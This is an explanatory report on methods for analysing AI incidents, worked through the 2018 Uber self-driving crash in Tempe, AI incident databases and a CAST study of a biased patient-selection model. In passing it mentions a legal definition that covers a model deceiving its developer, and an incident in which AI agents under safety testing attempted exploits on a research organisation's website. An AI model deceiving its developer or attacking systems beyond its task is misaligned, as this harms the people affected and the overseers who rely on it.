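# Choosing and validating methods for analysing AI incidents across people, organisations and technology

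## AI incidents, the records kept of them and what an analysis is for

AI incident analysis is the study of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. To explain how the harm came about, analysts usually have to examine not only the software but also the people who operated it, the companies that built and deployed it, and the authorities that allowed them to do so. Their methods come mostly from safety science, which developed through the study of accidents in industry and transport. Four methods recur: AcciMap places causes on levels from government down to the front line, CAST identifies inadequate control, FRAM models how ordinary variations in work combine, and HFACS sorts human and organisational causes into fixed categories. They were not designed for AI, so it is an open question how well each one applies to AI incidents.

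### The Tempe crash

One of the best documented AI incidents happened on the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, when a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, obtained the car's logs, the cabin video and the operator's streaming records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses these records to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision.

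The car was a Volvo XC90 doing about 44 mph. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and "other". The software predicted an object's path partly from its past positions, but discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It treated an object with no recorded positions as stationary. So for most of the approach the software judged that Herzberg was either standing still or travelling along the neighbouring lane with the traffic, and out of the car's way in both cases. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

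The software registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. The engineers had worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so they had built in a one-second pause during which the software could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. The operator got no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if braking within a set limit (about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road) could still prevent the crash. With 0.2 seconds left, it could not, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

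The car came with Volvo's automatic emergency braking as standard, but Uber had it switch off whenever the self-driving software was active because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on. In the simulation, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. This was a manufacturer's simulation that assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, was broadly consistent with it.

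The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed, was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked up about a second before the crash, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

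She was alone because Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two to one about five months earlier. A camera faced her, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched hers. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. Arizona did not require developers to submit an application or get a permit if a person sat in the car, and the federal road safety regulator invited them to submit a safety self-assessment but did not require it.

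Congress charges the NTSB with determining the probable cause of an accident. In this case, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of safeguards against automation complacency as contributing factors. Automation complacency is the decline in attention that occurs when a person supervises a machine that seldom fails. The NTSB also listed the drug-impaired pedestrian's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight. All of these, including the probable cause, are contributory factors, meaning conditions, decisions or actions that helped to bring the incident about. They lie in different parts of a sociotechnical system, which is the people, organisations, rules and technology that together produce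 an outcome.

The same evidence can support an account that doesn't put any one cause first. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, coded 48 official, corporate and press documents on the crash and sorted his findings into five domains of risk (structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural). His broader analysis also identified factors that are not among the NTSB's contributing factors. For example, Uber's staff had no power to halt testing over a safety concern, and the company had picked Arizona partly for its light regulation, after California revoked its licences.

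### Chains of events and systems

Every method of analysis is based on some model of how accidents happen. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) divides these models into chain-of-event models and systemic models.

The oldest chain is Heinrich's, from the 1930s. Its five dominoes stand for social environment and ancestry, the fault of the person, the unsafe act or condition, the accident, and the injury. If one is removed, the injury does not follow. The model focuses mostly on the person nearest the harm, so an analyst who applied it to Tempe would probably stop at the operator.

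Reason's Swiss cheese model of 1990 includes causes further back from the accident. A system has several safety barriers, each with holes that open, close and shift, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason called the holes close to the accident active failures (the operator's glance at her phone) and the deeper ones latent conditions (nobody reviewing the cabin video). He thought latent conditions were the better target because one of them can produce many different active failures. Much of the NTSB's reasoning about Tempe fits this model. Its investigators wrote of layers of safety redundancy and faulted Uber for removing two of them, Volvo's braking and the second operator.

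Root cause analysis is a procedure for tracing the chain. Analysts set out a timeline, identify the active failures and then look for the latent conditions behind them. In the crudest version, they ask "why?" five times. Healthcare organisations adopted the method in the 1990s, with mixed results. Wong and Pawlicki report that practitioners often settled on a single cause and that many analyses ended at human error. Some of this reflects bad practice rather than a fault in the method, since hospitals gave analysts little protection from the interpersonal tensions that come with blame.

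In systemic models, causes can run in more than one direction. The two main ones are Rasmussen's, from 1997, and Leveson's, from 2004. An analyst using them asks what each part of the system was supposed to do for the others and what information it had. Wong and Pawlicki give the example of a clinic where staff make errors because a procedure is flawed, and the procedure stays flawed because staff under-report their errors, so the loop has no first cause.

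Leveson's model also allows for accidents in which no component fails, and Tempe comes close to being one. The self-driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and inspectors found no relevant mechanical defect. The pause before braking and the switching-off of Volvo's system both worked as designed. The misclassification could be called a failure, but the NTSB treated it as a known kind of limitation in developmental software, which Uber should have anticipated and managed. The operator plainly failed at her task, but her failure looks different in light of how the parts fitted together. The engineers restricted automatic braking because they counted on the operator to intervene. She had already driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the research that the NTSB reviewed shows that people get worse at catching a machine's failures the more rarely it fails,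 so Uber could rely on her less as the software performed better.

On the Swiss cheese view, the natural response to an incident is to add another barrier. Systemic theorists object that when a backup catches an error, nobody notices that the main safeguard failed, so it can decay further, and that a single cause, such as time pressure, can defeat two barriers at once. The two families overlap, however. Heinrich included social conditions, and Reason saw the need for a nonlinear view. Wong and Pawlicki still credit chain-based techniques with finding causes and improving safety.

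### What counts as an AI incident

Someone has to record an event before anyone can analyse it, and whether they do depends on how they define an incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, tried to supply a common definition in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), but it has not replaced the others. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the definitions now in use and found that they differ in how they treat harm that could have happened but did not.

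| Definition | What it covers | Does an event without actual harm count? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI incident" | Harm to health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or violation of rights, to which an AI system led directly or indirectly | No |
| AI Incident Database, "incident" | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, with an AI system implicated | Yes |
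| AIAAIC, "AI incident" | A sudden disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that the public comes to know of and that does harm or could do so | Yes |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | No |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | For frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones): injury or death from compromised model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises such a risk | Only in the case of deception |

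The Tempe crash meets every definition in the table except California's, which concerns a different kind of system. Fewer of the definitions cover a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. In August 2025 a Zoox robotaxi crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists this as Incident 1539 of the AI Incident Database, whose editors accept near harms. Judging by the incident's title, which mentions no collision or injury, it is not an incident in the OECD's sense. At most it is a "hazard", the OECD's separate term for an event that could plausibly lead to harm. (An AI-generated note in the OECD monitor likewise classes the development of AI-enabled weapons as a hazard because no harm has yet occurred.) The event would also fall below the EU AI Act's threshold, and SB 53 does not cover it at all. An analyst who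 worked only from incidents under those three definitions would miss it.

That would be a loss, because a near miss can share nearly all its contributory factors with a fatal accident. According to police calculations that Macrae cites, the car would have missed Herzberg if she had had time to walk another 2.1 feet. Uber's software, staffing and supervision would still have been just as deficient.

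Even an incident that meets a legal definition may not have a public record. California exempted reports of critical safety incidents from its public records law. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the EU's rules do not require the reports companies file to be published. Outsiders therefore depend largely on news-based records, which people compile from press reports and other public statements, without the internal evidence that the NTSB had.

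### The public collections

The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, takes submissions from anyone, and its editors group reports of the same event under one number. In mid-November 2026 the highest number on its home page was 1828, for an event in which AI agents under safety testing attempted exploits on the website of the research organisation Epoch AI. Because these numbers are identifiers, the highest one only approximates the number of incidents.

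The database is growing faster than before. Atherton, who writes its periodic roundups, counted 108 new incident numbers for November 2025 to January 2026 and 148 for May to July; by mid-November the numbering had advanced by another 210. This growth does not by itself show that harm is rising, because editors also add older cases. After reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases, which produced a dense cluster of Kosovo entries. The same batch included a wrongful arrest in Maryland from 2021. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors happened to research.

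The OECD runs a much larger collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which held about 18,100 incidents and hazards in October 2026. Its entries come from software rather than submissions. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, and the monitor identifies AI incidents and hazards from reputable international outlets. The monitor is about ten times larger than the other collection partly because it is automated and counts hazards, so the difference in size is a poor guide to which is more complete.

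AIAAIC (the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository) also accepts public submissions, under the broad definition in the table. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports under five schemes. The tracker collects no reports of its own, so it lacks any incidents that the database's editors missed.

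### Three purposes of an analysis

People turn to incident records for different reasons, and a method that serves one may be poor for another.

When an analysis aims to explain a single event, depth matters most. The NTSB's investigators could show why the software lost track of Herzberg because they had its classifications at intervals of a fraction of a second. They did not need to describe the crash in terms that would also suit a chatbot or a faulty facial recognition match.

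Finding patterns across many events requires a fixed set of categories that analysts apply to every record in the same way, even if much detail is lost. Counts can also mislead. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. They also find that news-based records over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English. In a case study, they searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. Two entries matched for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The 2024 entries covered one case each, but the 2025 entries together covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few of them described whole populations of users. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* avoids part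 of this problem by making a narrower claim. It groups reports from the OECD's incident monitor into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of media coverage, which is a measure of attention.

Choosing preventive measures is another separate task, because a correct explanation does not determine which measures to take. The NTSB listed the operator's distraction first among the causes of the Tempe crash, but it addressed all six of its recommendations to bodies that could change how such testing worked: the federal regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of motor vehicle administrators and Uber. Switching off Volvo's emergency braking was not the probable cause, but the simulations suggest that leaving it on would probably have saved Herzberg's life. A method for choosing measures therefore has to connect each factor with somebody who can act on it, and the case for a measure needs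 further evidence, such as a simulation or a trial.

Researchers judge methods by their reliability and validity. Reliability is the extent to which different analysts using the same method on the same incident reach the same result (inter-analyst reliability), or one analyst reaches it again later (intra-analyst reliability). Validity is the extent to which a result agrees with a standard outside the analysis, such as a reference analysis by experts. Two analysts who both stop at the distracted operator agree perfectly, but may both have missed most of what happened. In a study of patterns, poor reliability is enough to spoil the result, because the totals depend on who classified the incidents. For example, one analyst might file the Tempe crash under distraction and another under supervision.

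## AcciMap: decisions traced from government to the front line

An AcciMap shows the causes of one accident on a single page. The analyst divides the page into levels, with government at the top and equipment and surroundings at the bottom. The analyst then places each contributory factor on the level of the person or body behind it and draws arrows from causes to effects. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen developed the method with Svedung in the 1990s. Salmon, Hulme and colleagues (2020), in *The big picture on accident causation*, call it arguably the most popular accident analysis method in the peer-reviewed literature.

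### Why work drifts towards accidents

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, treated safety as a control task spread over many levels. Legislators set priorities, regulators and industry associations turn them into rules, companies fit the rules to their own operations, managers plan the work, and staff carry it out on a process that can hurt people. Information also has to travel back up, through logs, incident reports and reviews, because people at the top can't correct problems they don't know about. Goode, Read and colleagues (2016), in *Designing System Reforms*, call this two-way flow vertical integration and explain that accidents can happen without it. Rasmussen thought the flow was under strain because technology was changing much faster than management, and legislation was changing even more slowly.

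He was also sceptical of written rules as a standard for judging behaviour. People usually write instructions with one task in mind, but workers handle several at once, so in practice nobody follows instructions to the letter. Civil servants even work to rule as a form of strike. After an accident, an investigator can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule by doing what everyone normally did. Rasmussen was not surprised that accident reviews named human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80 percent of cases.

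Rasmussen replaced the focus on errors with a picture of work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. People constantly try small variations in how they do things, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers press for lower costs and workers look for less effort, and together these pressures push work away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. A safety campaign pushes against this movement, but only while someone keeps the campaign going.

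Rasmussen's main example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Equipment added at the shipyard, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had made it less stable. Separately, time pressure, the ship's move to a different port and the crew's working patterns had affected how it docked and left. People in different departments had made the decisions behind these problems at different times, each trying to be cost-effective, and none of them could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen concluded that a normal variation in one person's behaviour can trigger an accident that many other people have made possible. He argued that if a safety measure had blocked that trigger, another would very likely have caused the accident later.

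An AcciMap traces an accident's causes from the front line up to government. The example in Rasmussen's paper is a truck that went into a roadside ditch, ruptured its tank and spilled oil into a drinking-water supply. Snow, a narrow road, another truck in the way and excessive speed appear near the bottom of the map. The higher levels show the haulier's schedules and the competition it faced, the road maintenance budget, the regulations for tank design and dangerous goods, and national transport policy.

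### The ten steps

Early accounts of the method described its phases only in outline. Wong and Pawlicki set out the latest guidelines, which have ten steps:

1. Decide the aim and scope of the analysis.
2. Collect the data.
3. Adapt the levels to the system in question, adding or renaming some if necessary.
4. Draw an ActorMap, which shows the people and organisations with responsibility for safety at each level.
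5. Set out the flow of events.
6. Identify the contributory factors.
7. Place each factor on the level of the actor it belongs to.
8. Draw arrows between factors where one helped to cause another.
9. Review and finalise the diagram.
10. Have subject-matter experts check it.

Wong and Pawlicki try the steps on a radiotherapy error in which staff aimed the beam 10 cm from the right place. The patient had refused the usual positioning tattoo, so staff used a temporary marker, which was later confused with a bony landmark in the paperwork. The analysis had a narrow scope, so it used only three levels: departmental management, clinical processes, and equipment and surroundings. In one chain, managers gave too little thought to how people would read the data sheet, so its wording was confusing, which contributed to the wrong set-up. A full analysis would add levels for hospital management, for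 regulators and professional bodies, and for government and those who pay for care.

None of the ten steps produces a recommendation, although Wong and Pawlicki take it that one should follow.

### A fragment for the Tempe crash

The table applies steps 6 to 8 to the crash, using evidence from the NTSB's report. It has an arrow only where changing the first factor would probably have changed the second or prevented the collision.

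| No. | Level | Factor | Arrow to | Grounds for the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State government | Arizona required no application or permit for testing with a person in the car | 3 | An application with a plan for inattentive operators would have exposed the lack of one |
| 2 | Regulatory bodies | The federal regulator made safety self-assessments voluntary | 3 | A compulsory assessment, properly evaluated, could have exposed the same gap |
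| 3 | Company management | Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan | 4, 5, 6 | Nobody had the job of weighing what each of these choices did to the overall risk |
| 4 | Operational management | Uber cut the crew from two to one | 7, collision | The change put more demands on the remaining operator and removed a second pair of eyes |
| 5 | Operational management | Supervisors rarely reviewed the cabin video | 7 | The NTSB found that poor oversight contributed to the operator's long distraction |
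| 6 | Technical management | Engineers switched off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it | Collision | In Volvo's simulations the braking avoided the pedestrian or greatly reduced the speed |
| 7 | Driving | The operator was looking at her phone | Collision | An attentive operator would probably have had time to react |
| 8 | Equipment | The software never identified the pedestrian or predicted her path | Collision | It registered the danger too late to avoid her within its braking limits |

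The evidence for the arrows gets weaker towards the top. Measurements and simulations support the arrows that end at the collision, but those from factor 3 depend on a guess about what a safety department would have done. The guess is fairly safe for the emergency braking, because after the crash Uber made Volvo's system available while its own software was driving, so the technical conflict had a solution. It is less safe for the crew, because a new display had made monitoring simpler, and a safety manager might have accepted that as a reason for having one operator.

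Correcting factors 1 and 2 would have made a difference only if an official had read Uber's plan critically and been able to insist on changes. The NTSB evidently saw this, since it recommended that Arizona and the federal regulator evaluate the documents as well as require them. There is no arrow from factor 2 to factor 1 because the lack of federal rules does not explain why Arizona had so few. That lack applied to every state, and had prompted some to write their own rules.

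Factor 5 is a failure of vertical integration because the camera recorded what managers needed to know about how operators behaved, but that information did not reach the managers.

### The case for the method

Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, applied eight methods to the Tempe collision and recommended AcciMap. Their map is much larger than the fragment above, with 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events on eight levels. The top two levels are international influences and national committees. They judged that only AcciMap and CAST, of the eight methods, typically cover every level from equipment to government policy and budgets. This coverage matters for prevention because their map led to 21 possible recommendations across all eight levels, from international testing standards to putting phones in the glovebox.

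AcciMap also has no fixed list of causes, so an analyst can record any factor they find. For example, Stanton and colleagues report that Arizona's governor encouraged Uber to test in his state. An analyst can add this directly to an AcciMap, whereas a list of causes made for aviation would probably have no category for it.

The third attraction of an AcciMap is that it fits on a single page. Stanton and colleagues argue that the diagram shows the complexity of a collision more explicitly than a typical narrative report. According to Wong and Pawlicki, health workers have found AcciMaps relatively intuitive to learn but time-consuming to produce, which limits how widely they can be used. Stanton and colleagues accept that investigators could not make one for each of Britain's roughly 1,700 road deaths a year, and propose keeping them for major collisions and types of collision that keep recurring.

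Their comparison deserves somewhat less weight because they scored the methods partly against Rasmussen's principles of accident causation, and they admit it is no surprise that his method did well. They also rated ease of use themselves. However, Stanton had helped to create one of the competing methods and still preferred AcciMap. Based on the review, the RAC Foundation, a British transport charity, chose AcciMap for a trial of a new kind of road collision investigation.

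The one principle AcciMap failed to meet was drift, even though drift is central to Rasmussen's theory. An AcciMap has no time axis, so the cut in crew and the operator's growing familiarity with the route at Tempe would appear as static boxes, if at all. Stanton and colleagues suggest adding feedback-loop diagrams to show how a system moved from safe to unsafe.

Their map also shows how easily an AcciMap can include errors when the evidence is poor. They worked from a short preliminary report and press coverage, before the NTSB had finished its investigation. They wrote that the road had no lighting, suggested that the pedestrian might therefore have missed the signs against crossing, and recommended better highway lighting. The NTSB's final report describes a road lit by street lights, with five of the six nearby lamps working when police arrived. They also wrote that Uber disabled Volvo's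 braking to give a smoother ride, but the final report describes a conflict between Volvo's system and Uber's. Most AI incidents never get a final report, so mistakes like these would usually stay in the map. The *RCIP Feasibility Study*, written for the RAC Foundation's trial, requires analysts to mark unknowns and uncertainties on an AcciMap, so that readers can tell which recommendations rest on evidence and which on expert judgement.

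### What counts as a factor, and what counts as a link

The main complaint against AcciMap is about the same freedom that its advocates like. The ten steps give no criteria for when a condition is important enough to be a factor, or how strong a connection must be to justify an arrow. For example, the Tempe fragment leaves out a brick pattern on the central reservation that looked like a footpath and led towards the place where the pedestrian crossed. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash, and another analyst could reasonably include the pattern on a level for local government.

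Links are harder still. Stanton and Salmon's *Actor Map and AcciMap*, a paper on the same crash, describes the wider influences on the map as necessary for the collision to occur. That is a strong claim about, say, missing international standards, and it is hard to see how anyone could check it. Claiming only that these influences made the collision more likely would be easier to defend, but it would allow far more links.

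One way to make AcciMaps more consistent is to standardise the procedure. In a thesis on the method, Branford wrote guidelines for making AcciMaps, had several people use them independently on the same accident, and compared the results with each other and with those of AcciMap experts. The maps had similarities, but each participant's map differed from the experts' and from every other participant's. Some differences didn't affect the meaning or likely outcome of the analysis. Others did matter, but changing the procedure could feasibly remove them. A third group also mattered but was arguably unavoidable, because these differences came from steps that require judgement or leave room for error and differing interpretations.

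Another response is to add a classification scheme. Goode and colleagues did this for a national reporting system covering outdoor activities in Australia, such as canyoning and school camps. Organisations describe what happened and what they think contributed, and the researchers code the reports using a list of actors and factors arranged by AcciMap level. They can then combine a year's incidents in one map. In workshops, practitioners used these maps to design preventive measures. Many of their plans improved the flow of information between levels, but most did nothing about the gradual erosion of safe practice, perhaps because an AcciMap doesn't show it. In *Road Collision Investigation Project*, Stanton (2022) developed similar taxonomies for British road collisions. However, analysts who use such schemes give up some of AcciMap's open vocabulary, and a scheme made for canyoning or freight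 lorries needs reworking before it can be used elsewhere.

*The Accident Network (AcciNet)*, by Salmon, Hulme and colleagues, introduced a method that organises the diagram around tasks. The analyst first builds a network of the tasks that people and machines perform, then attaches each contributory factor to a task. The unwatched video at Tempe, for example, would belong to the task of supervising operators. The network also includes normal performance, so the software's pause before braking could appear in it. Software can be an actor in its own right, which is useful for analysing AI incidents. However, Salmon, Hulme and colleagues had not formally tested the method's reliability and validity when they introduced it, and analysts must still use judgement to decide which factors to attach.

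### The Post Office Horizon scandal

Sidhu and colleagues describe incident analysis as still nascent in AI safety, and researchers have looked to older technology for lessons. Baber, King and colleagues made AcciMaps of a British case in *What can the Post Office 'Horizon' scandal teach about Artificial Intelligence deployment?* (2025). Horizon was accounting software, not AI, used in Post Office branches. It reported shortfalls of money that may never have existed, and the Post Office blamed the subpostmasters who ran the branches. Hundreds were convicted of fraud or theft and thousands more had to repay the supposed losses, according to *What went wrong with Horizon* (2021), on the blog Bentham's Gaze. A court eventually found the system "not remotely robust". The public inquiry later concluded that it is almost impossible to establish how many people suffered (quoted by Howl in *Without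 professional standards in tech, an AI Post Office scandal is inevitable*).

Baber and colleagues based their maps of individual cases on a review of evidence and newspaper reports. They describe causes in widely separated parts of the system. The software had severe technical faults. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, influenced Post Office managers' decisions to prosecute. The law required courts to presume that a computer was working correctly unless somebody proved otherwise. An analysis that stopped at the faulty code would have missed this presumption, which made the software's output so hard for a subpostmaster to challenge.

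Their main conclusion is that different sorts of "black box" across the cases together meant that Horizon lacked transparency for everyone involved. At least part of this opacity came from people. Bentham's Gaze attributes the scandal to the prosecution's failure to disclose enough information. Horizon was conventional software, so it didn't have the opacity of a neural network, whose calculations even its makers struggle to interpret. An AI system can be opaque in both ways. An analyst using an AcciMap therefore needs to find out, at each level, who lacked information about the system and whether somebody else had it and could have passed it on.

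## STAMP and CAST: accidents as failures of control

Analysts using an AcciMap decide what counts as a contributory factor. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed a stricter test. In her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), accidents result from inadequate control, meaning that some part of the system failed to keep its behaviour within safe limits. To analyse an accident with this model, analysts use CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) to work out what the limits were, who or what had to enforce them, and why the enforcement was inadequate.

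### Constraints, controllers and feedback

The basic unit of STAMP is the safety constraint, a condition that the system must always satisfy. For example, the power must never be on while an access door is open. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) explains that controllers enforce these constraints. A controller can be a person, a computer, a company or a regulator. It acts on a process through control actions, such as opening a valve or approving a product, and gets feedback about the results. It chooses its actions using a process model, which represents the current state of the process and how that state can change. In a person this is a mental model, while a thermostat's process model needs only one or two variables. Some constraints need no controller. An example in Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* is an old railway signal with weights that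 dropped the arm to "stop" if the cable broke.

A system's control structure consists of its controllers and the links between them. Analysts draw it as a diagram with the most powerful controllers at the top. Leveson built on Rasmussen's levels, but added a second hierarchy for the people who develop a system, alongside the one for those who operate it. Arrows in a control structure represent commands or information, whereas an arrow in an AcciMap means that one factor helped to cause another. The control structure includes these arrows even where nothing went wrong, so an analyst can notice where one is missing.

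Leveson illustrates the model with an accident at a chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere. Every component worked as specified, so more reliable components would not have helped. The programmers needed a different constraint, that water must be flowing whenever catalyst is.

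Control requires four conditions, which Leveson took from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. An accident can follow if any of them is missing:

1. A goal. A controller can do its job perfectly and still cause harm if the relevant constraint is not part of that job. The reactor's computer had no goal of keeping the reactor cool. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had no manager whose sole job was to assess the risk of its road tests.
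2. The means to act. Uber's engineers had made the software pause for a second before braking and had switched off Volvo's emergency brakes.
3. A model of the process. A controller with a wrong model picks an action that would suit some other situation. The software at Tempe predicted that the pedestrian would stay out of the car's way.
4. The ability to observe the process. Without feedback, even a good model goes out of date. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators had an indicator that showed the signal sent to a valve, not the valve's actual position. The operator at Tempe got no alert when the software's pause began.

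### Why Leveson rejects root causes and failure probabilities

Older safety engineering tools are based on the assumption that accidents begin with the failure of a part or a person. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that this assumption no longer explains enough accidents, largely because of software. Software, which does not wear out or stop at random, usually contributes to an accident by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe.

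Her main example is a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Staff were restarting the plant after maintenance, and everyone believed the liquid they used to warm the reactors could not react with the catalyst. That was true of the original catalyst, but its composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. This time the two reacted and produced gas. A protection system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as it was designed to do, and this trapped the gas inside. The operators increased the heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising.

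Leveson looks beyond operator error, where many investigators would stop, to what the operators had to work with. They had no training in starting up the plant. Operators without the necessary experience had written the instructions, and no safety engineer had reviewed them. Government inspectors mostly checked that Shell had the right documents. Leveson could only guess at some of the managers' reasons, because the original investigators had not asked for them.

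An analyst who traces a chain of events backwards can always go one step further. Leveson therefore regards a "root cause" as only the place where the analyst stopped, and people who want someone to blame tend to stop once they find a suitable person. The analyst also chooses how to explain the link between one event and the next. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, after the pilot entered "R" for a radio beacon called Rozo and the navigation computer matched this to a different beacon near Bogotá. Leveson's 2004 paper lists seven explanations for that step, from the pilot's failure to check the new course to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each fully explains what happened, so an analyst's choice of one may depend more on the analyst than on the crash.

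She makes a related point about smoking in slides published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. Some smokers never get lung cancer and some non-smokers do, so anyone who accepted only direct, linear causes would have to conclude that smoking doesn't cause the disease. Weak oversight and pressure to cut costs cause accidents in the same indirect way.

This criticism fits the NTSB's work on Tempe less well, since its recommendations looked well beyond the operator.

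Leveson's objection to failure probabilities follows from the same accidents. Engineers have traditionally estimated risk from how likely components are to fail and how severe the results would be. This calculation would have missed the accident at the English reactor because no component failed. Leveson instead defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints. This avoids numbers that nobody knows, but it's hard to see how a company that could afford only one of two expensive fixes would use this definition to choose between them. The company would probably still want some idea of how often each problem arises.

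### CAST on a model that chose patients for extra care

Walsh and Schulker, data scientists at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, applied the five steps of CAST to entry 124 of the AI Incident Database (*Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, 2025). The entry is about a health system that used a machine learning model to choose patients for a "high-risk care management" programme, which gave extra care to people with complex needs.

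The first step is to assemble basic information. The loss was death or injury. The hazard, meaning the system state that could lead to this loss, was that the system did not enrol high-risk patients. The safety constraint is therefore that the system must enrol them.

The analysts then set out the events. The programme was expensive, so places were limited. Developers trained the model on past insurance claims to predict each patient's future costs, which they used as a stand-in for medical need. The hospitals automatically enrolled patients who scored above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th for evaluation. A later study found that Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score. As Kroll, Smart and colleagues explain in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than white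 patients with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers had been concerned about bias but had not seen that their choice of stand-in would cause it.

The second step is to draw the control structure. Walsh and Schulker included administrators, machine learning engineers, the model, doctors and patients. The engineers train the model and the administrators decide whether to approve it. Both the model and the doctors can enrol patients in the programme or release them from it, and the model can also refer patients to the doctors.

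In the third step, the analyst examines each controller's part in the loss. Following teaching notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the analyst records the controller's safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the context that explains them and the flaws in its process model. According to MIT's summary of a CAST report on a laboratory testing error, the aim is to find out why unsafe actions seemed reasonable at the time, without blaming individuals. The table gives Walsh and Schulker's results.

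| Controller | Responsibility | Part in the loss | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Distribute medical resources effectively | Approved a model that predicted an imperfect stand-in for need | They could not see how the model worked and had no feedback on how well it did in use |
| Machine learning engineers | Build a model for distributing those resources | Chose the imperfect stand-in | They knew little of the medical and social context, had no better measure of need, and got no feedback from use |
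| The model | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Did not assign some of them | It predicted future claims, not future needs |
| Doctors | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Did not assign some of them | The model enrolled patients automatically, and the doctors trusted it and had a similar bias |

The fourth step covers flaws in the structure as a whole. The most important was missing feedback. Doctors, administrators and engineers all lacked information about the model's decisions and its performance in use. Walsh and Schulker suggest monitoring the number of active chronic conditions among enrolled patients, which could have exposed the difference between the groups. Communication was also poor. The doctors and administrators didn't know how the model assigned its scores, and the engineers lacked those groups' medical and social knowledge. The model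 also had a great deal of authority. It could instead have advised doctors or audited their decisions, but Walsh and Schulker point out that this would work only if the doctors did not share its bias.

The last step is an improvement programme, for which they make four recommendations:

1. Include subject experts and diverse panels in designing and reviewing the model.
2. Train the model to predict something other than cost, such as the number of active chronic conditions.
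3. Collect and publish the model's decisions with patients' identities removed, so that doctors, administrators and patients can see trends between groups.
4. Explore other ways of dividing the work between the model and the doctors.

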